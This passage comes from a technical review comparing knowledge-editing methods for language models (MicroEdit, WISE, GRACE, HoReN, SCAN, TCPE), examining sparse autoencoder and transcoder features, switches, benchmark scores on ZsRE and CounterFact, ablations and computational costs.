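| Active features per token | 192 (0.15%) | 400 (0.61%) |
| Decoder weights | 537 million | 268 million |
| Decoder weights selected by one token | 786,000 | 1.6 million |
| Most one-token edits with no shared features | 682 | 163 |

Editing the features selected for one token changes few weights compared with other editors. NMKE, for example, changes about 25 to 30 million weights in each layer it edits on LLaMA-3-8B. But a MicroEdit update probably involves more than one token. If the Humphrey question and its answer take up ten tokens that share no selected features, the edit would change 1,920 decoder vectors, or 7.9 million weights.

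An SAE can reduce knowledge entanglement, but 1,000 edits are too many for each to have its own features. Even at one token per edit, they require 192,000 selections from 131,072 features on LLaMA-3-8B. On Mistral-7B, they require 400,000 selections, an average of about six per feature.

How much harm this causes depends on which features the edits share. If each edit to LLaMA-3-8B selected 192 features at random, two edits would share only 0.28 features on average, but after 1,000 edits, the later ones would together have changed about 148 of the first edit's 192 features. If all active features were also equally strong, and the residuals had equal lengths and random directions, plain gradient descent would shift the first edit's output by a total of only about a tenth of the length of one residual.

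Real selections are not random. ZsRE consists of short questions, many of them about people, and some features probably respond to nearly all of them. If 20 of the 192 features were active in every question, each later edit would have an overlap of at least 20/192, or about 0.10, with the first. The total shift would then be about

0.104 × √999 ≈ 3.3

residuals, more than enough to undo the edit. A few very common features could therefore do far more damage than the sharing that the size of the dictionary makes unavoidable. An editor could use its mask to leave such features unchanged, but MicroEdit selects features only by how active they are.

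### Which details does the paper leave open?

The equations leave open several choices that could affect other facts, including whether MicroEdit trains the decoder's bias, b. The paper says MicroEdit trains the SAE's decoder, which would normally include b, but its update rule covers only the decoder vectors. If b also changes, each edit shifts ẑ by the same vector for every question on the edited path, even a question that shares no features with the edited one. In the usual SAE design, the encoder also subtracts b from its input, so training b would change the activations that earlier edits rely on.

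It is also unclear how MicroEdit handles several tokens. TopK selects features separately for each token, but the mask has only one set of features per edit. That set could combine the features from every token or from only some tokens. Using only the last token would keep the update small, but for a longer answer such as "University of Michigan", the model must predict correctly at several positions.

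It is also unclear which tokens the switch should use. The paper averages the ARD over the "edited tokens", but a new question has no tokens marked as edited. If the average covers the whole prompt, a long passage before the Humphrey question could determine which path the model takes. The pseudocode shows one decision per query, but not whether the switch checks again as the model writes its answer.

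The paper doesn't specify the number of training steps in each stage or whether Adam is reset for each edit. Adam keeps running averages of past gradients. If these carry over between edits, Adam can keep moving the previous edit's decoder vectors even when their current gradients are zero. The mask as written wouldn't prevent this, because it applies to the gradient and not to the update Adam computes from it.

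### How is this different from a side memory?

MicroEdit is structured as a side memory with a switch. The SCAN paper, by Liu and colleagues, calls editors "steer-based" if they change a model's hidden states instead of its weights. MicroEdit also fits that description, although it trains the SAE's weights to produce the change.

MicroEdit is most similar to WISE, which edits a copy of an MLP matrix. The copy starts out identical to the original, so both paths give the same output before any edits. MicroEdit's edited path differs from the start because of the SAE's reconstruction error. It also replaces the whole residual stream at that layer, including what earlier layers added, while WISE replaces only one MLP layer's output. WISE uses its edits when they would cause a large shift, whereas MicroEdit uses them when the shift would be small.

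MicroEdit could avoid the reconstruction error by adding only the edited part to the original vector:

z_new = z + the sum of f_j Δd_j over the active features

A question that activated none of the edited features would then keep exactly the same vector, even without a switch. Questions that activated some of those features would still have their vectors changed, so a switch could still be useful, but it would no longer be needed to keep the SAE's reconstruction error from affecting the model.

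MicroEdit's design advantage over WISE is that the content of a question determines which decoder vectors the SAE uses. In WISE, every question on the edited path uses the full merged matrix. In MicroEdit, a question about a ship can pass through the SAE without using most of the vectors that the Humphrey edit changed.

However, the added module is large. The SAE for LLaMA-3-8B has about 1.07 billion weights, split equally between the encoder and decoder. EleutherAI's file for layer 28, from the same set, is 2.15 GB, about 13% of the model's size at 16-bit precision. The encoder must also process every question, including unrelated ones, because the switch uses the reconstruction to choose a path. This adds roughly 7% to the multiplications per token.

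A WISE copy of one MLP matrix in the same model would have 59 million weights. MicroEdit's decoder has about nine times as many, so a higher score than WISE could come partly from the extra weights. A comparison would have to give both methods the same number of trainable weights to separate the effect of sparse features from the effect of size.

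## How much does MicroEdit retain after thousands of edits?

Wang and colleagues tested MicroEdit without matching the editors by size. They made up to 1,000 ZsRE edits in a row to LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, one fact at a time, and compared MicroEdit with ROME, MEMIT, MEND, GRACE, WISE and two kinds of fine-tuning. These are some of the results on LLaMA-3-8B, with reliability, generalization and locality in each cell:

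| Editor | 1 edit | 10 edits | 100 edits | 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroEdit | 1.00 / 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.93 / 0.78 / 0.95 | 0.89 / 0.71 / 0.97 | 0.87 / 0.65 / 1.00 |
| WISE | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.84 | 0.86 / 0.80 / 0.99 | 0.71 / 0.64 / 1.00 | 0.61 / 0.57 / 1.00 |
| GRACE | 0.90 / 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.28 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.39 / 1.00 |
| MEMIT | 0.88 / 0.69 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.69 / 0.98 | 0.76 / 0.70 / 0.89 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
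| ROME | 0.99 / 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.42 / 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.07 / 0.07 / 0.01 | 0.02 / 0.02 / 0.01 |

After 1,000 edits, MicroEdit had the highest average across the three scores, at 0.84, followed by GRACE at 0.76 and WISE at 0.73. Plain fine-tuning scored 0.62 on the edited questions but only 0.02 on locality.

An unedited LLaMA-3-8B scores 0.27 on ZsRE, so GRACE's usual paraphrase score of 0.28 means its edits hardly carried over to new wording. GRACE's score of 0.39 at 1,000 edits is probably an error or a quirk of that run, since the score was 0.28 again at 3,000. After 1,000 edits, MicroEdit achieved 82% of the possible gain over 0.27 on edited questions and 52% on paraphrases, while WISE achieved 47% and 41%.

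MicroEdit's advantage was smaller on Mistral-7B and appeared only in longer sequences of edits. After one edit, MicroEdit had a mean score of 0.88, compared with 0.98 for WISE, mostly because it scored only 0.68 on paraphrases. After 10 and 100 edits, the two means differed by no more than 0.03. After 1,000, MicroEdit scored 0.80 on edited questions, 0.68 on paraphrases and 0.98 on locality. Its mean was 0.82, compared with 0.76 for WISE.

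### Correcting longer passages

These are the perplexities on SelfCheckGPT, where lower is better:

| Edits | MicroEdit, LLaMA | WISE, LLaMA | GRACE, LLaMA | MicroEdit, Mistral | WISE, Mistral | GRACE, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.83 | 15.83 | 15.83 | 11.06 | 11.06 | 11.06 |
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.47 | 1.03 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 1.04 | 1.22 | 9.18 | 1.04 | 1.47 | 7.23 |
| 100 | 1.10 | 1.41 | 9.92 | 1.24 | 2.48 | 11.09 |
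| 600 | 2.26 | 3.70 | 9.94 | 2.20 | 6.22 | 9.24 |

A perplexity of 2.26 means that the model gave the correct tokens an average probability of about 44% (a geometric mean). The average was 27% with WISE on the same model and 6% without editing. MicroEdit's locality was at least 0.99 throughout. Its advantage over the baselines is clearest here, although its perplexity on LLaMA-3-8B doubled between 100 and 600 edits, and Wang and colleagues didn't test longer sequences of edits on this dataset.

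### From 1,000 to 10,000 edits

Wang and colleagues continued the ZsRE test on LLaMA-3-8B. The numbers in parentheses are means recalculated from the three scores.

| Edits | MicroEdit | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.87 / 0.65 / 1.00 (0.84) | 0.90 / 0.39 / 1.00 (0.76) | 0.61 / 0.57 / 1.00 (0.73) |
| 3,000 | 0.83 / 0.59 / 1.00 (0.81) | 0.89 / 0.28 / 1.00 (0.72) | 0.47 / 0.44 / 1.00 (0.64) |
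| 5,000 | 0.80 / 0.54 / 1.00 (0.78) | 0.90 / 0.27 / 1.00 (0.72) | 0.42 / 0.40 / 1.00 (0.61) |
| 10,000 | 0.72 / 0.47 / 1.00 (0.73) | not tested | not tested |

The paper reports that MicroEdit improves on the second-best method by 12% at 5,000 edits. That figure depends on a mean of 0.66 for GRACE, but GRACE's three scores average 0.72, so MicroEdit's lead is 6 points. The paper also gives GRACE a mean of 0.78 at 100 edits, but its scores average 0.73.

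The correction makes MicroEdit look worse than it probably is, because the ordinary mean overstates how well GRACE does. The harmonic mean is 0.73 for MicroEdit at 5,000 edits, 0.52 for GRACE and 0.51 for WISE. GRACE's scores also changed so little between 1 and 5,000 edits that its ordinary mean at 10,000 would probably be about the same as MicroEdit's, with far better recall of the edited questions but almost no transfer to paraphrases.

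MicroEdit's reliability fell gradually, by about 1.5 to 2 points per thousand edits, whereas ROME and MEMIT collapsed suddenly. Wang and colleagues attribute the decline to polysemantic neurons, which they consider nearly unavoidable in current language models. But MicroEdit doesn't change the model's neurons, so if shared units are the cause, they are features of the SAE, which was meant to keep the facts separate.

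The scores are averages over all the edits, so they don't show whether the earliest edits degraded most, as we would expect if later edits overwrite earlier ones.

### What do the ablations show?

Wang and colleagues removed parts of MicroEdit and repeated the test with 1,000 ZsRE edits on LLaMA-3-8B:

| Version | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full MicroEdit | 0.87 | 0.65 | 1.00 |
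| Without the switch | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Without the first training stage | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| Without TopK | 0.27 | 0.27 | 1.00 |

When every question went through the edited SAE, a third of the unrelated answers changed. The full method's perfect locality therefore depends on the switch, which sends unrelated questions around the SAE. Locality would still be perfect if the features were badly entangled, as long as the switch kept those questions away from them.

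The locality score of 0.67 is more informative about the features, but it includes damage from the SAE's reconstruction error and possibly from the edits. Wang and colleagues mention only the reconstruction error. Testing the unedited SAE without the switch would separate the two. If its locality were also about 0.67, the 1,000 edits would have added almost no damage, and the case for sparse features would be much stronger. If it were close to 1, the edits would account for nearly all of the loss.

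Removing the switch did not bring back any lost edits. The score on edited questions fell slightly, when it should have risen if the switch had been rejecting many of them. So at 1,000 edits, the missing answers were probably overwritten in the decoder or never learned properly. Paraphrases also mostly seem to reach the edited path, unlike in GRACE, but the edit often doesn't work for them, perhaps because the new wording activates different features.

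Without the first training stage, the switch probably bypassed many of the edits, as in the toy example with one active feature.

The result without TopK probably can't show whether sparsity reduces interference between facts, because the edits seem to have had no effect. Wang and colleagues say that edit overshooting caused pronounced forgetting of unrelated knowledge, but locality was 1.00, so the model forgot nothing that this test measures. The other two scores equal the unedited model's 0.27. Their second explanation, that the reconstruction distance became hard to control, is the likeliest. An SAE trained with 192 active features reconstructs poorly when all its features can be active, so the switch probably sent every question down the original path.

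### How sensitive is the switch?

Wang and colleagues also varied the switch's threshold, again with 1,000 edits on LLaMA-3-8B:

| Threshold | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 0.45 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 0.55 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| 0.65 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.75 |

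If a third of the unrelated questions that pass through the SAE get a different answer, as in the test without the switch, then about 9% of unrelated questions passed through at a threshold of 0.55, 45% at 0.65 and 82% at 0.75. These estimates are rough, and probably low for the smaller thresholds, because answers to questions that the SAE reconstructs well should change less often. Still, they suggest that most unrelated questions have distances in a narrow band just above the chosen threshold. A modest shift in the kind of question people ask could therefore cause many more unrelated questions to pass through the SAE.

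The distances separate edited prompts from unrelated text much more cleanly on SelfCheckGPT. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the greater diversity of SelfCheckGPT's texts, but the difference in format may be enough to explain it. In the paper's examples, the edited prompts begin "This is a Wikipedia passage about", while the unrelated text is informal prose about a sleepless night. A switch could separate these by format alone. A harder test would use Wikipedia passages about people the edits didn't cover as the unrelated text.

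The row for 0.55 has the same threshold, model, dataset and number of edits as the main result, but its locality is 0.97 instead of 1.00. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* that accompanies the paper, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain that they report a single run because repeating the deterministic procedure gives identical results. If so, the two tests must have differed in some other way. A deterministic procedure can also give different results when the facts or their order change, and the paper doesn't measure that variation. This omission matters most for the small gaps on Mistral-7B.

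### Why do 192 features and layer 30 work best?

MicroEdit did best on LLaMA-3-8B with k = 192. Wang and colleagues argue that a smaller k leaves out features that a fact needs, while a larger one makes facts share too many features. Both effects are plausible, but using a different k from the one the SAE was trained with probably also worsens its reconstructions and disrupts the switch. To isolate the effect of sharing, researchers would have to compare SAEs trained with different values of k, setting the threshold separately for each.

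Later layers also worked better than early and middle ones. Wang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that late layers encode facts more explicitly. An edit at layer 30 of 32 may also work better because it only has to push the output toward certain tokens and few layers remain to interfere. Hase and colleagues' results with ROME are a reason for caution, since the layers where edits worked best were a poor guide to where a fact was stored.

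### How would it compare with stronger editors?

The MicroEdit paper mentions AlphaEdit but doesn't test it. It leaves out neuron-selection editors such as NSE, so readers can't tell whether SAE features work better than the model's own neurons. It also leaves out the batch version of MEMIT, which held up much better than the sequential version in the WISE experiments.

No independent replication of MicroEdit seems to have appeared, and three later papers that test similar editors, *LOKI*, *HoReN* and *SCAN*, don't include it. The next best option is to compare results across papers, which is most reasonable for Mistral-7B. *LOKI* reports almost the same WISE scores as the MicroEdit paper on that model, so the two setups are probably similar. (GRACE is an exception, with a reliability of 1.00 in *LOKI* and 0.78 in the MicroEdit paper.) These are the scores after 1,000 ZsRE edits:

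| Editor | Source of the scores | Edited questions | Paraphrases | Unrelated questions | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroEdit | Wang and colleagues, MicroEdit | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| WISE | Wang and colleagues, MicroEdit | 0.66 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| WISE | *LOKI* | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| AlphaEdit | *LOKI* | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| LOKI | *LOKI* | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
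| MEMIT, batch version | Wang and colleagues, WISE | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.68 |

LOKI changes the model's own weights. It chooses which layers to edit for each fact and restricts the update Δ so that WΔᵀ = 0, which means the update acts only on activation directions that the original matrix W maps to zero. It clearly beat MicroEdit on edited questions and paraphrases but changed more answers to unrelated questions.

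AlphaEdit would have been a serious competitor on LLaMA-3-8B too. On the instruction-tuned version of that model, *LOKI* reported that AlphaEdit scored 0.76 on edited questions, 0.88 on paraphrases and 0.65 on unrelated questions. *HoReN* (Fang, Xie and Ran, 2026) reported 0.98, 0.92 and 0.78. AlphaEdit has no switch, so its score on unrelated questions is best compared with the 0.67 that MicroEdit scored without one. MicroEdit's sparse features therefore protected unrelated answers about as well as AlphaEdit's constrained updates did in *LOKI*, and somewhat worse than they did in *HoReN*.

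MicroEdit compares better over longer sequences of edits. In the HoReN tests on Llama-3.1-8B, AlphaEdit's locality fell from 0.65 after 2,000 edits to 0.03 after 5,000. MicroEdit's locality was still 1.00 after 5,000 edits, though on the older model. The neuron-selection editor NMKE retained more edits than MicroEdit after 5,000 but changed far more unrelated answers.

### Is a better lookup enough?

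HoReN itself is the most difficult comparison for MicroEdit, because it does well without separating features at all. It stores each edit in its own entry, as GRACE does, and changes only how it finds the right one. It scales every key and every query to length 1, so that it compares directions instead of distances. Before looking for a match, it moves the query q slightly toward the stored keys K:

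p = softmax(20 · qKᵀ)

q_new = normalize(pK)

q ← normalize(0.9q + 0.1q_new)

For a paraphrase, p usually puts most of its weight on one key, and q moves toward that key. If their cosine similarity was 0.78, it rises to about 0.82, which passes a threshold of 0.80. An unrelated question is about equally far from many keys, so it hardly gets closer to any of them.

With 1,000 ZsRE edits on Llama-3.1-8B, comparing directions raised the paraphrase score from 0.07 to 0.33, and the extra step raised it to 0.93. Locality stayed at about 0.99. All three scores were still above 0.89 after 50,000 edits. HoReN adds about 4.1 million parameters per thousand edits. At 10,000 edits, that is 41 million parameters, less than a tenth the size of MicroEdit's decoder.

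These results suggest that storing edits separately and recognizing paraphrases can raise ZsRE scores more than editing shared features does. They also show that ZsRE is an easy dataset for a switch. On WikiBigEdit, where the unrelated questions share subjects and relations with the edits, HoReN's locality was only 0.63 to 0.68. MicroEdit's switch hasn't been tested on questions like these. Wang and colleagues also tested 1,000 edits each in German and French, and MicroEdit again performed well against GRACE and WISE, but those questions are translations of ZsRE.

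### Two measurements that are missing

The MicroEdit paper reports no benchmarks of general ability like those Liu and colleagues used for NMKE. Suresh and Hariharan found that general ability declined gradually as AlphaEdit edits accumulated, and that the rate depended on the model.

MicroEdit might do better because of its switch, but that depends on how many math problems and exam questions would still go through the SAE, where a third of unrelated ZsRE answers changed. Counting these inputs would take one pass through each benchmark, without generating answers.

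The paper also doesn't measure how many features different edits share, although its main argument depends on that number. The 18% overlap it reports is between the model's neurons, before the SAE is involved. Measuring the overlap between SAE features on the same ten statements would show whether the SAE reduces it. Liu and colleagues later compared the features of different prompts for SCAN, which uses transcoders.

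A stronger test would record the active features for all 1,000 edits and check whether an edit is more likely to disappear when later edits change more of its features. Running this test without the switch would also show whether the unrelated questions whose answers changed were the ones that activated the most heavily edited features.

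## How do editors built on transcoders choose what to change?

MicroEdit selects features by how active they are, so it may change features that respond to almost every question and have little to do with the answer. A transcoder, which reproduces an MLP layer's output from its input, allows a more informed choice because each of its features links a pattern in the input to part of the output. SCAN, by Liu and colleagues, follows these links backward from the old answer and edits features that contributed to it. *Precise and Interpretable Editing of Code Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Xue, Bolik and colleagues, 2026) introduces TCPE, which replaces one MLP layer with a transcoder and limits ROME's update to the active features.

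### How does SCAN trace an answer back to features?

SCAN uses an attribution graph, which shows how much each part of a model contributed to one prediction. Anthropic researchers developed these graphs in *Circuit Tracing* (2025), where transcoders replace the model's MLP layers.

To edit a fact, SCAN runs the model on a prompt such as "The mother tongue of Thomas Joannes Stieltjes is". It uses a public transcoder for every layer and gives the graph four kinds of nodes:

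- the embedding of each token
- every feature that is active at each token
- the part of each MLP output that the transcoder fails to reproduce
- the old answer, here "Dutch"

An edge measures the direct influence of one node on a later one. SCAN could find it by removing the first node and rerunning the model, but that would take far too many runs. It uses a derivative instead:

A_vu = z_u · ∂M_v/∂z_u

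Here z_u is the activation of node u and M_v is the activation of node v. The score is high if u is very active and the vector it writes strongly drives v.

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), a software library for building such graphs, makes these direct effects exact. It holds the model's attention patterns and normalization factors fixed, so that each feature's input is a weighted sum of the earlier nodes. But the graph then can't show why attention moved information from one token to another. This matters for facts, because attention has to carry information about Stieltjes from the name to the end of the prompt.

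A feature can also influence the answer through other features. Suppose that feature 1 influences feature 2 with a strength of 0.5, feature 2 influences "Dutch" with a strength of 0.4, and feature 1 also influences "Dutch" directly, with a strength of 0.1. With rows for the node that receives the influence and columns for its source,

A = [0, 0, 0; 0.5, 0, 0; 0.1, 0.4, 0]

Squaring the matrix gives all the two-step paths. There is only one here, from feature 1 through feature 2 to the answer, with a strength of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. There are no three-step paths, so A³ is zero. SCAN adds up paths of every length:

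B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

In the example, feature 1 has a total influence of 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 on the answer, three times its direct influence. The sum always ends after a finite number of steps, because influence only flows forward through the model.

SCAN then prunes the graph. For each node, it ranks the incoming influences by their values in B and keeps the largest ones until they account for a set share of the total (98% or 99%, depending on the model). It also removes nodes that no longer influence anything.

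### Which features does SCAN edit?

About half of the nodes in the pruned graphs are at the last token of the prompt, and more than 75% are at either that token or the last token of the subject. The features at the subject are mostly in early layers, and those at the end of the prompt are mostly in middle and late layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that early layers identify the subject and later ones combine it with the relation to find the answer.

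Many of the later features are too general to edit safely. Liu and colleagues compared the Stieltjes prompt with "Arend Lijphart is a native speaker of", whose answer is also "Dutch". Both prompts activated feature 13366 in layer 19 and feature 410 in layer 24. The tokens that the first feature promotes most include "Spanish", "English" and "Arabic", and those for the second include "Korean", "Japanese" and "Russian". Both features seem to represent languages in general, so changing their output for Stieltjes could also change the answer for Lijphart.

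Neither feature was active anywhere within the two people's names. SCAN therefore edits only those features in the pruned graph that are active at the subject's last token. It keeps the model frozen and trains the features' decoder vectors for 50 steps to make the new answer more likely. The change to the residual stream is

h_new = h + Σ_u z_u (d̂_u − d_u)

where d_u is a feature's original decoder vector and d̂_u is the edited one. SCAN adds only the difference that the edit makes, while the model's own MLP layers keep running as before. Unlike MicroEdit, it therefore doesn't pass the transcoder's reconstruction errors on to the model.

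### When does a stored edit apply?

SCAN also has a switch. For each new prompt, it builds another attribution graph, selects features in the same way, and compares them with the set V_A that it stored for an edit. With V_B for the new prompt's features, the Jaccard similarity is

J = (features in both sets) / (features in at least one set)

SCAN applies the edit if J is above 0.25. If both sets contain 100 features, this means they share more than 40, since 40 shared features out of 160 distinct ones gives a J of exactly 0.25.

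Liu and colleagues tested this rule on 1,000 CounterFact edits with different choices of features. The table shows how often the similarity was correctly above 0.25 for a paraphrase and correctly below 0.25 for a prompt about another subject.

| Features compared | Paraphrases accepted, Qwen3-8B | Other subjects rejected, Qwen3-8B | Paraphrases accepted, Gemma2-2B | Other subjects rejected, Gemma2-2B |
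|---|---|---|---|---|
| All in the pruned graph | 42.1% | 40.9% | 41.4% | 40.4% |
| Active at the subject's last token | 99.2% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 92.1% |
| Not active at the prompt's last token | 68.9% | 88.0% | 57.3% | 86.1% |
| Meeting both conditions | 97.8% | 95.5% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

The switch would be useless if it included all the features, because an edited prompt then had slightly more in common with a prompt about another person than with its own paraphrase. This is probably because CounterFact's neighboring prompts ask about the same relation and have the same answer. Restricting the comparison to the subject's last token solves most of this problem.

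The same test roughly measures how entangled features are. Even at the subject's last token, two prompts about different subjects shared about 27% of their selected features in Qwen3-8B. In the MicroEdit paper, unrelated statements shared at most 18% of neurons. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the CounterFact prompts were related and SCAN keeps only influential features, but transcoders clearly don't give each fact its own features.

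A switch that relies on the subject may also have trouble with other questions about the same person. The model reads from left to right, so when the relation comes after the name, as in "Thomas Joannes Stieltjes was born in", the activations at the name can't depend on the relation. The relation can still affect which of those features the graph keeps, but an edit to Stieltjes's mother tongue might well apply to a question about his birthplace. Liu and colleagues describe the birthplace prompt as a rephrasing of the original one, so applying the edit there might count as a success. CounterFact's neighboring prompts don't test for this because they are all about other subjects.

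It is also unclear how SCAN would find the subject in an ordinary question. The datasets mark the subject in the edited prompts, but users don't mark it in their questions, and many questions have no single subject.

### How well does SCAN work after 1,000 edits?

Liu and colleagues made 1,000 edits to each of three models and compared SCAN with six other editors. The table shows four of these seven editors. Each cell gives reliability, generalization and locality, rounded to whole percentages.

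| Model | Editor | CounterFact | ZsRE | WikiFactDiff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | AlphaEdit | 55 / 18 / 33 | 74 / 60 / 48 | 77 / 67 / 56 |
| | GRACE | 100 / 0 / 100 | 99 / 24 / 100 | 98 / 51 / 99 |
| | MELO | 70 / 42 / 46 | 69 / 56 / 92 | 79 / 69 / 95 |
| | SCAN | 100 / 89 / 92 | 100 / 98 / 100 | 100 / 93 / 90 |
| Qwen3-8B | AlphaEdit | 92 / 26 / 75 | 97 / 77 / 87 | 70 / 61 / 69 |
| | GRACE | 100 / 1 / 100 | 100 / 27 / 100 | 100 / 46 / 99 |
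| | MELO | 88 / 32 / 65 | 79 / 67 / 99 | 72 / 61 / 97 |
| | SCAN | 100 / 98 / 93 | 100 / 95 / 100 | 100 / 89 / 90 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | AlphaEdit | 98 / 40 / 46 | 94 / 82 / 78 | 93 / 87 / 64 |
| | GRACE | 100 / 1 / 100 | 100 / 27 / 100 | 100 / 59 / 99 |
| | MELO | 90 / 60 / 48 | 88 / 70 / 89 | 84 / 74 / 92 |
| | SCAN | 100 / 87 / 95 | 100 / 91 / 100 | 100 / 87 / 89 |

SCAN had by far the best balance of the three scores. Its advantage was largest on CounterFact, where no other editor scored nearly as well on paraphrases without also changing many neighboring answers. It was somewhat weaker on the smaller Llama3.2-1B, where it scored 80% on ZsRE paraphrases.

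Some of the competing editors may be capable of better results than this comparison shows. AlphaEdit's low scores on Gemma2-2B are consistent with those in Suresh and Hariharan's study, which suggested that the model's architecture was the cause. The comparison also leaves out WISE, MicroEdit and HoReN, which have better switches than GRACE.

In a longer test, Liu and colleagues made up to 3,000 edits and measured general ability on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. The model edited with SCAN scored close to the original model throughout. Scores for models edited with MEMIT, and with RECT, a related editor that restricts the weight changes, fell almost to zero after 2,000 edits.

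### Do the scores come from sparse editing or from the switch?

Liu and colleagues attribute SCAN's stability to sparsity, because each update is restricted to a few features that matter to the fact. But SCAN never changes the model's original weights, so reliably applying edits only to relevant inputs would produce much the same results, even without sparsity.

As with GRACE, the perfect reliability follows from this design, because an edited prompt always matches what the editor stored for it. The paper also seems to describe storing a separate copy of the edited decoder vectors for each fact. If so, a later edit can't overwrite an earlier one, even if both facts use exactly the same features.

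We would also expect these benchmark scores from a frozen model with a working switch, because a math problem that matches no stored edit goes through the original model.

Locality is more informative, because on CounterFact the switch sometimes makes mistakes. According to the overlap test, it would wrongly accept 6.9% of the prompts about other subjects in Qwen3-8B and 7.9% in Gemma2-2B. After 1,000 edits, 7.1% and 8.0% of the answers to neighboring prompts had changed. These similar rates suggest that when the switch applied an edit by mistake, the answer almost always changed. If sparse features kept facts separate, many of those answers should have stayed the same. The evidence is imperfect, because the overlap test compared each prompt with only one edit, and a complete system would have to check all of them.

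Two further tests, which Liu and colleagues do not report, would help to separate the effects. One is to keep SCAN's switch but replace its sparse edit with a single stored vector, as in GRACE. If the scores stayed the same, the choice of features would matter only for recognizing questions. The other is to remove the switch and put all the edits into one shared set of decoder vectors, which would show how much the edits interfere with each other and with unrelated facts.

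### What does a graph for every question cost?

Most switches do little more than compare vectors, but SCAN has to trace the model's computation for every new prompt. Hanna and colleagues explain that the standard algorithm needs one backward pass through the model for each node whose inputs it traces. The number of active features grows in proportion to the prompt's length, and the size of the matrix A grows with the square of the number of nodes.

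SCAN's settings list 8,192 nodes, which is probably an upper limit. If the library traces 256 nodes at a time, the default in PyPI's *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, tracing all of them would take 32 large backward passes before the model can answer. Liu and colleagues report no running times. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts a version of the tool, says on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, that users get a graph within a few seconds. At three seconds per graph, 10,000 questions would take more than eight hours, plus the time to answer them.

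The transcoders also take up a lot of space. For Qwen3-8B, SCAN uses 163,840 features in each of 36 layers. The encoders and decoders together have about 48 billion weights, six times as many as the model. For Gemma2-2B, whose transcoders have only 16,384 features per layer, the total is about 2 billion weights, close to the size of the model. Hanna and colleagues keep the decoders on disk and load them when needed, which saves memory but not storage.

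SCAN's edits may also be large. Its settings list 300 features for Qwen3-8B. If it saves that many decoder vectors for each fact, an edit takes up 1.2 million weights, while HoReN adds only about 4,100 parameters per fact.

### Do the features in a graph belong to one fact?

In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) reversed the order. They first edited a fact in Gemma-2-2B with MEMIT, then used attribution graphs to look for features whose role had changed. They used the same cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature can write to all later layers, before and after the edit.

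Editing the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome changed the features for the two cities, as expected, but also many features for related topics. Those that became active included features for Roman antiquity, Romulus and Remus, and rival popes. Those that became inactive included features for the French Revolution and French port cities.

One of the features that disappeared promotes French words and responds to phrases such as "Grand Palais at Paris". It was also among the top features for the other French facts in the set of 25 edits. An editor that changed this feature's decoder vector to edit a fact about the Eiffel Tower could therefore change those facts too.

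Friedman and Song found that changing a single feature rarely had much effect on the answer, which they attribute to concepts being split across several features. Changing a whole group of features in the unedited model worked better. Using the top 5% of the features that appeared after the edit raised the score for the new answer by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Choosing by influence worked about as well or better for suppressing the old answer.

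This gives some support to SCAN's way of finding features that produce the old answer. It also suggests that those features may not be the best ones for producing a new answer, although SCAN can compensate by training their decoder vectors.

Friedman and Song also found that a transcoder can become less accurate when someone edits the underlying model. After one MEMIT edit, their score for how much of the computation the features explain fell by about 0.3 on the edited prompt but hardly changed on neighboring prompts. Training the transcoder further on ordinary text didn't restore the score. SCAN avoids this problem by leaving the model's weights unchanged, and TCPE avoids it by making the transcoder part of the model.

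### How does TCPE combine ROME with a transcoder?

Xue and colleagues trained a transcoder to reproduce the MLP in layer 19 of CodeLlama-7b-Instruct, a model for programming, and then replaced the MLP with it. Training the version with 16,384 features took about 2 hours and 20 minutes on one GPU. Every input passes through the transcoder, so an edit can affect any of them.

The editor treats the transcoder's decoder as ROME treats an MLP's output matrix. The edited key k\* now contains feature activations, almost all of which are zero. ROME would make the update Δ = r uᵀ/(uᵀk\*), with u = C⁻¹k\*, which usually changes every column. TCPE calculates the same update but keeps only the columns of features in a set S, whose activations in k\* are above a cutoff. For any key k, the output then shifts by

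Δ_S k = r · (Σ_(j in S) u_j k_j) / (uᵀk\*)

Set the cutoff to zero, so that S contains exactly the active features of k\*. Every feature outside S has k\*_j = 0 and contributes nothing to uᵀk\*. The sum over S is therefore equal to uᵀk\*, and

Δ_S k\* = r

The edit still installs the new value exactly. For another key k, only features active in both k and k\* contribute to the shift. If the two keys share no active features, the shift is zero, whatever C is.

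For example, if a layer has four features, with k\* = (2, 1, 0, 0) and u = (0.5, 0.2, −0.1, 0.3), then uᵀk\* = 1.2.

| Key | Features shared with k\* | Overlap with ROME's full update | Overlap with TCPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited key (2, 1, 0, 0) | Both | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0, 1, 3) | None | 0.67 | 0 |
| (0, 2, 0, 1) | Second | 0.58 | 0.33 |
| (2, 0, 3, 0) | First | 0.58 | 0.83 |

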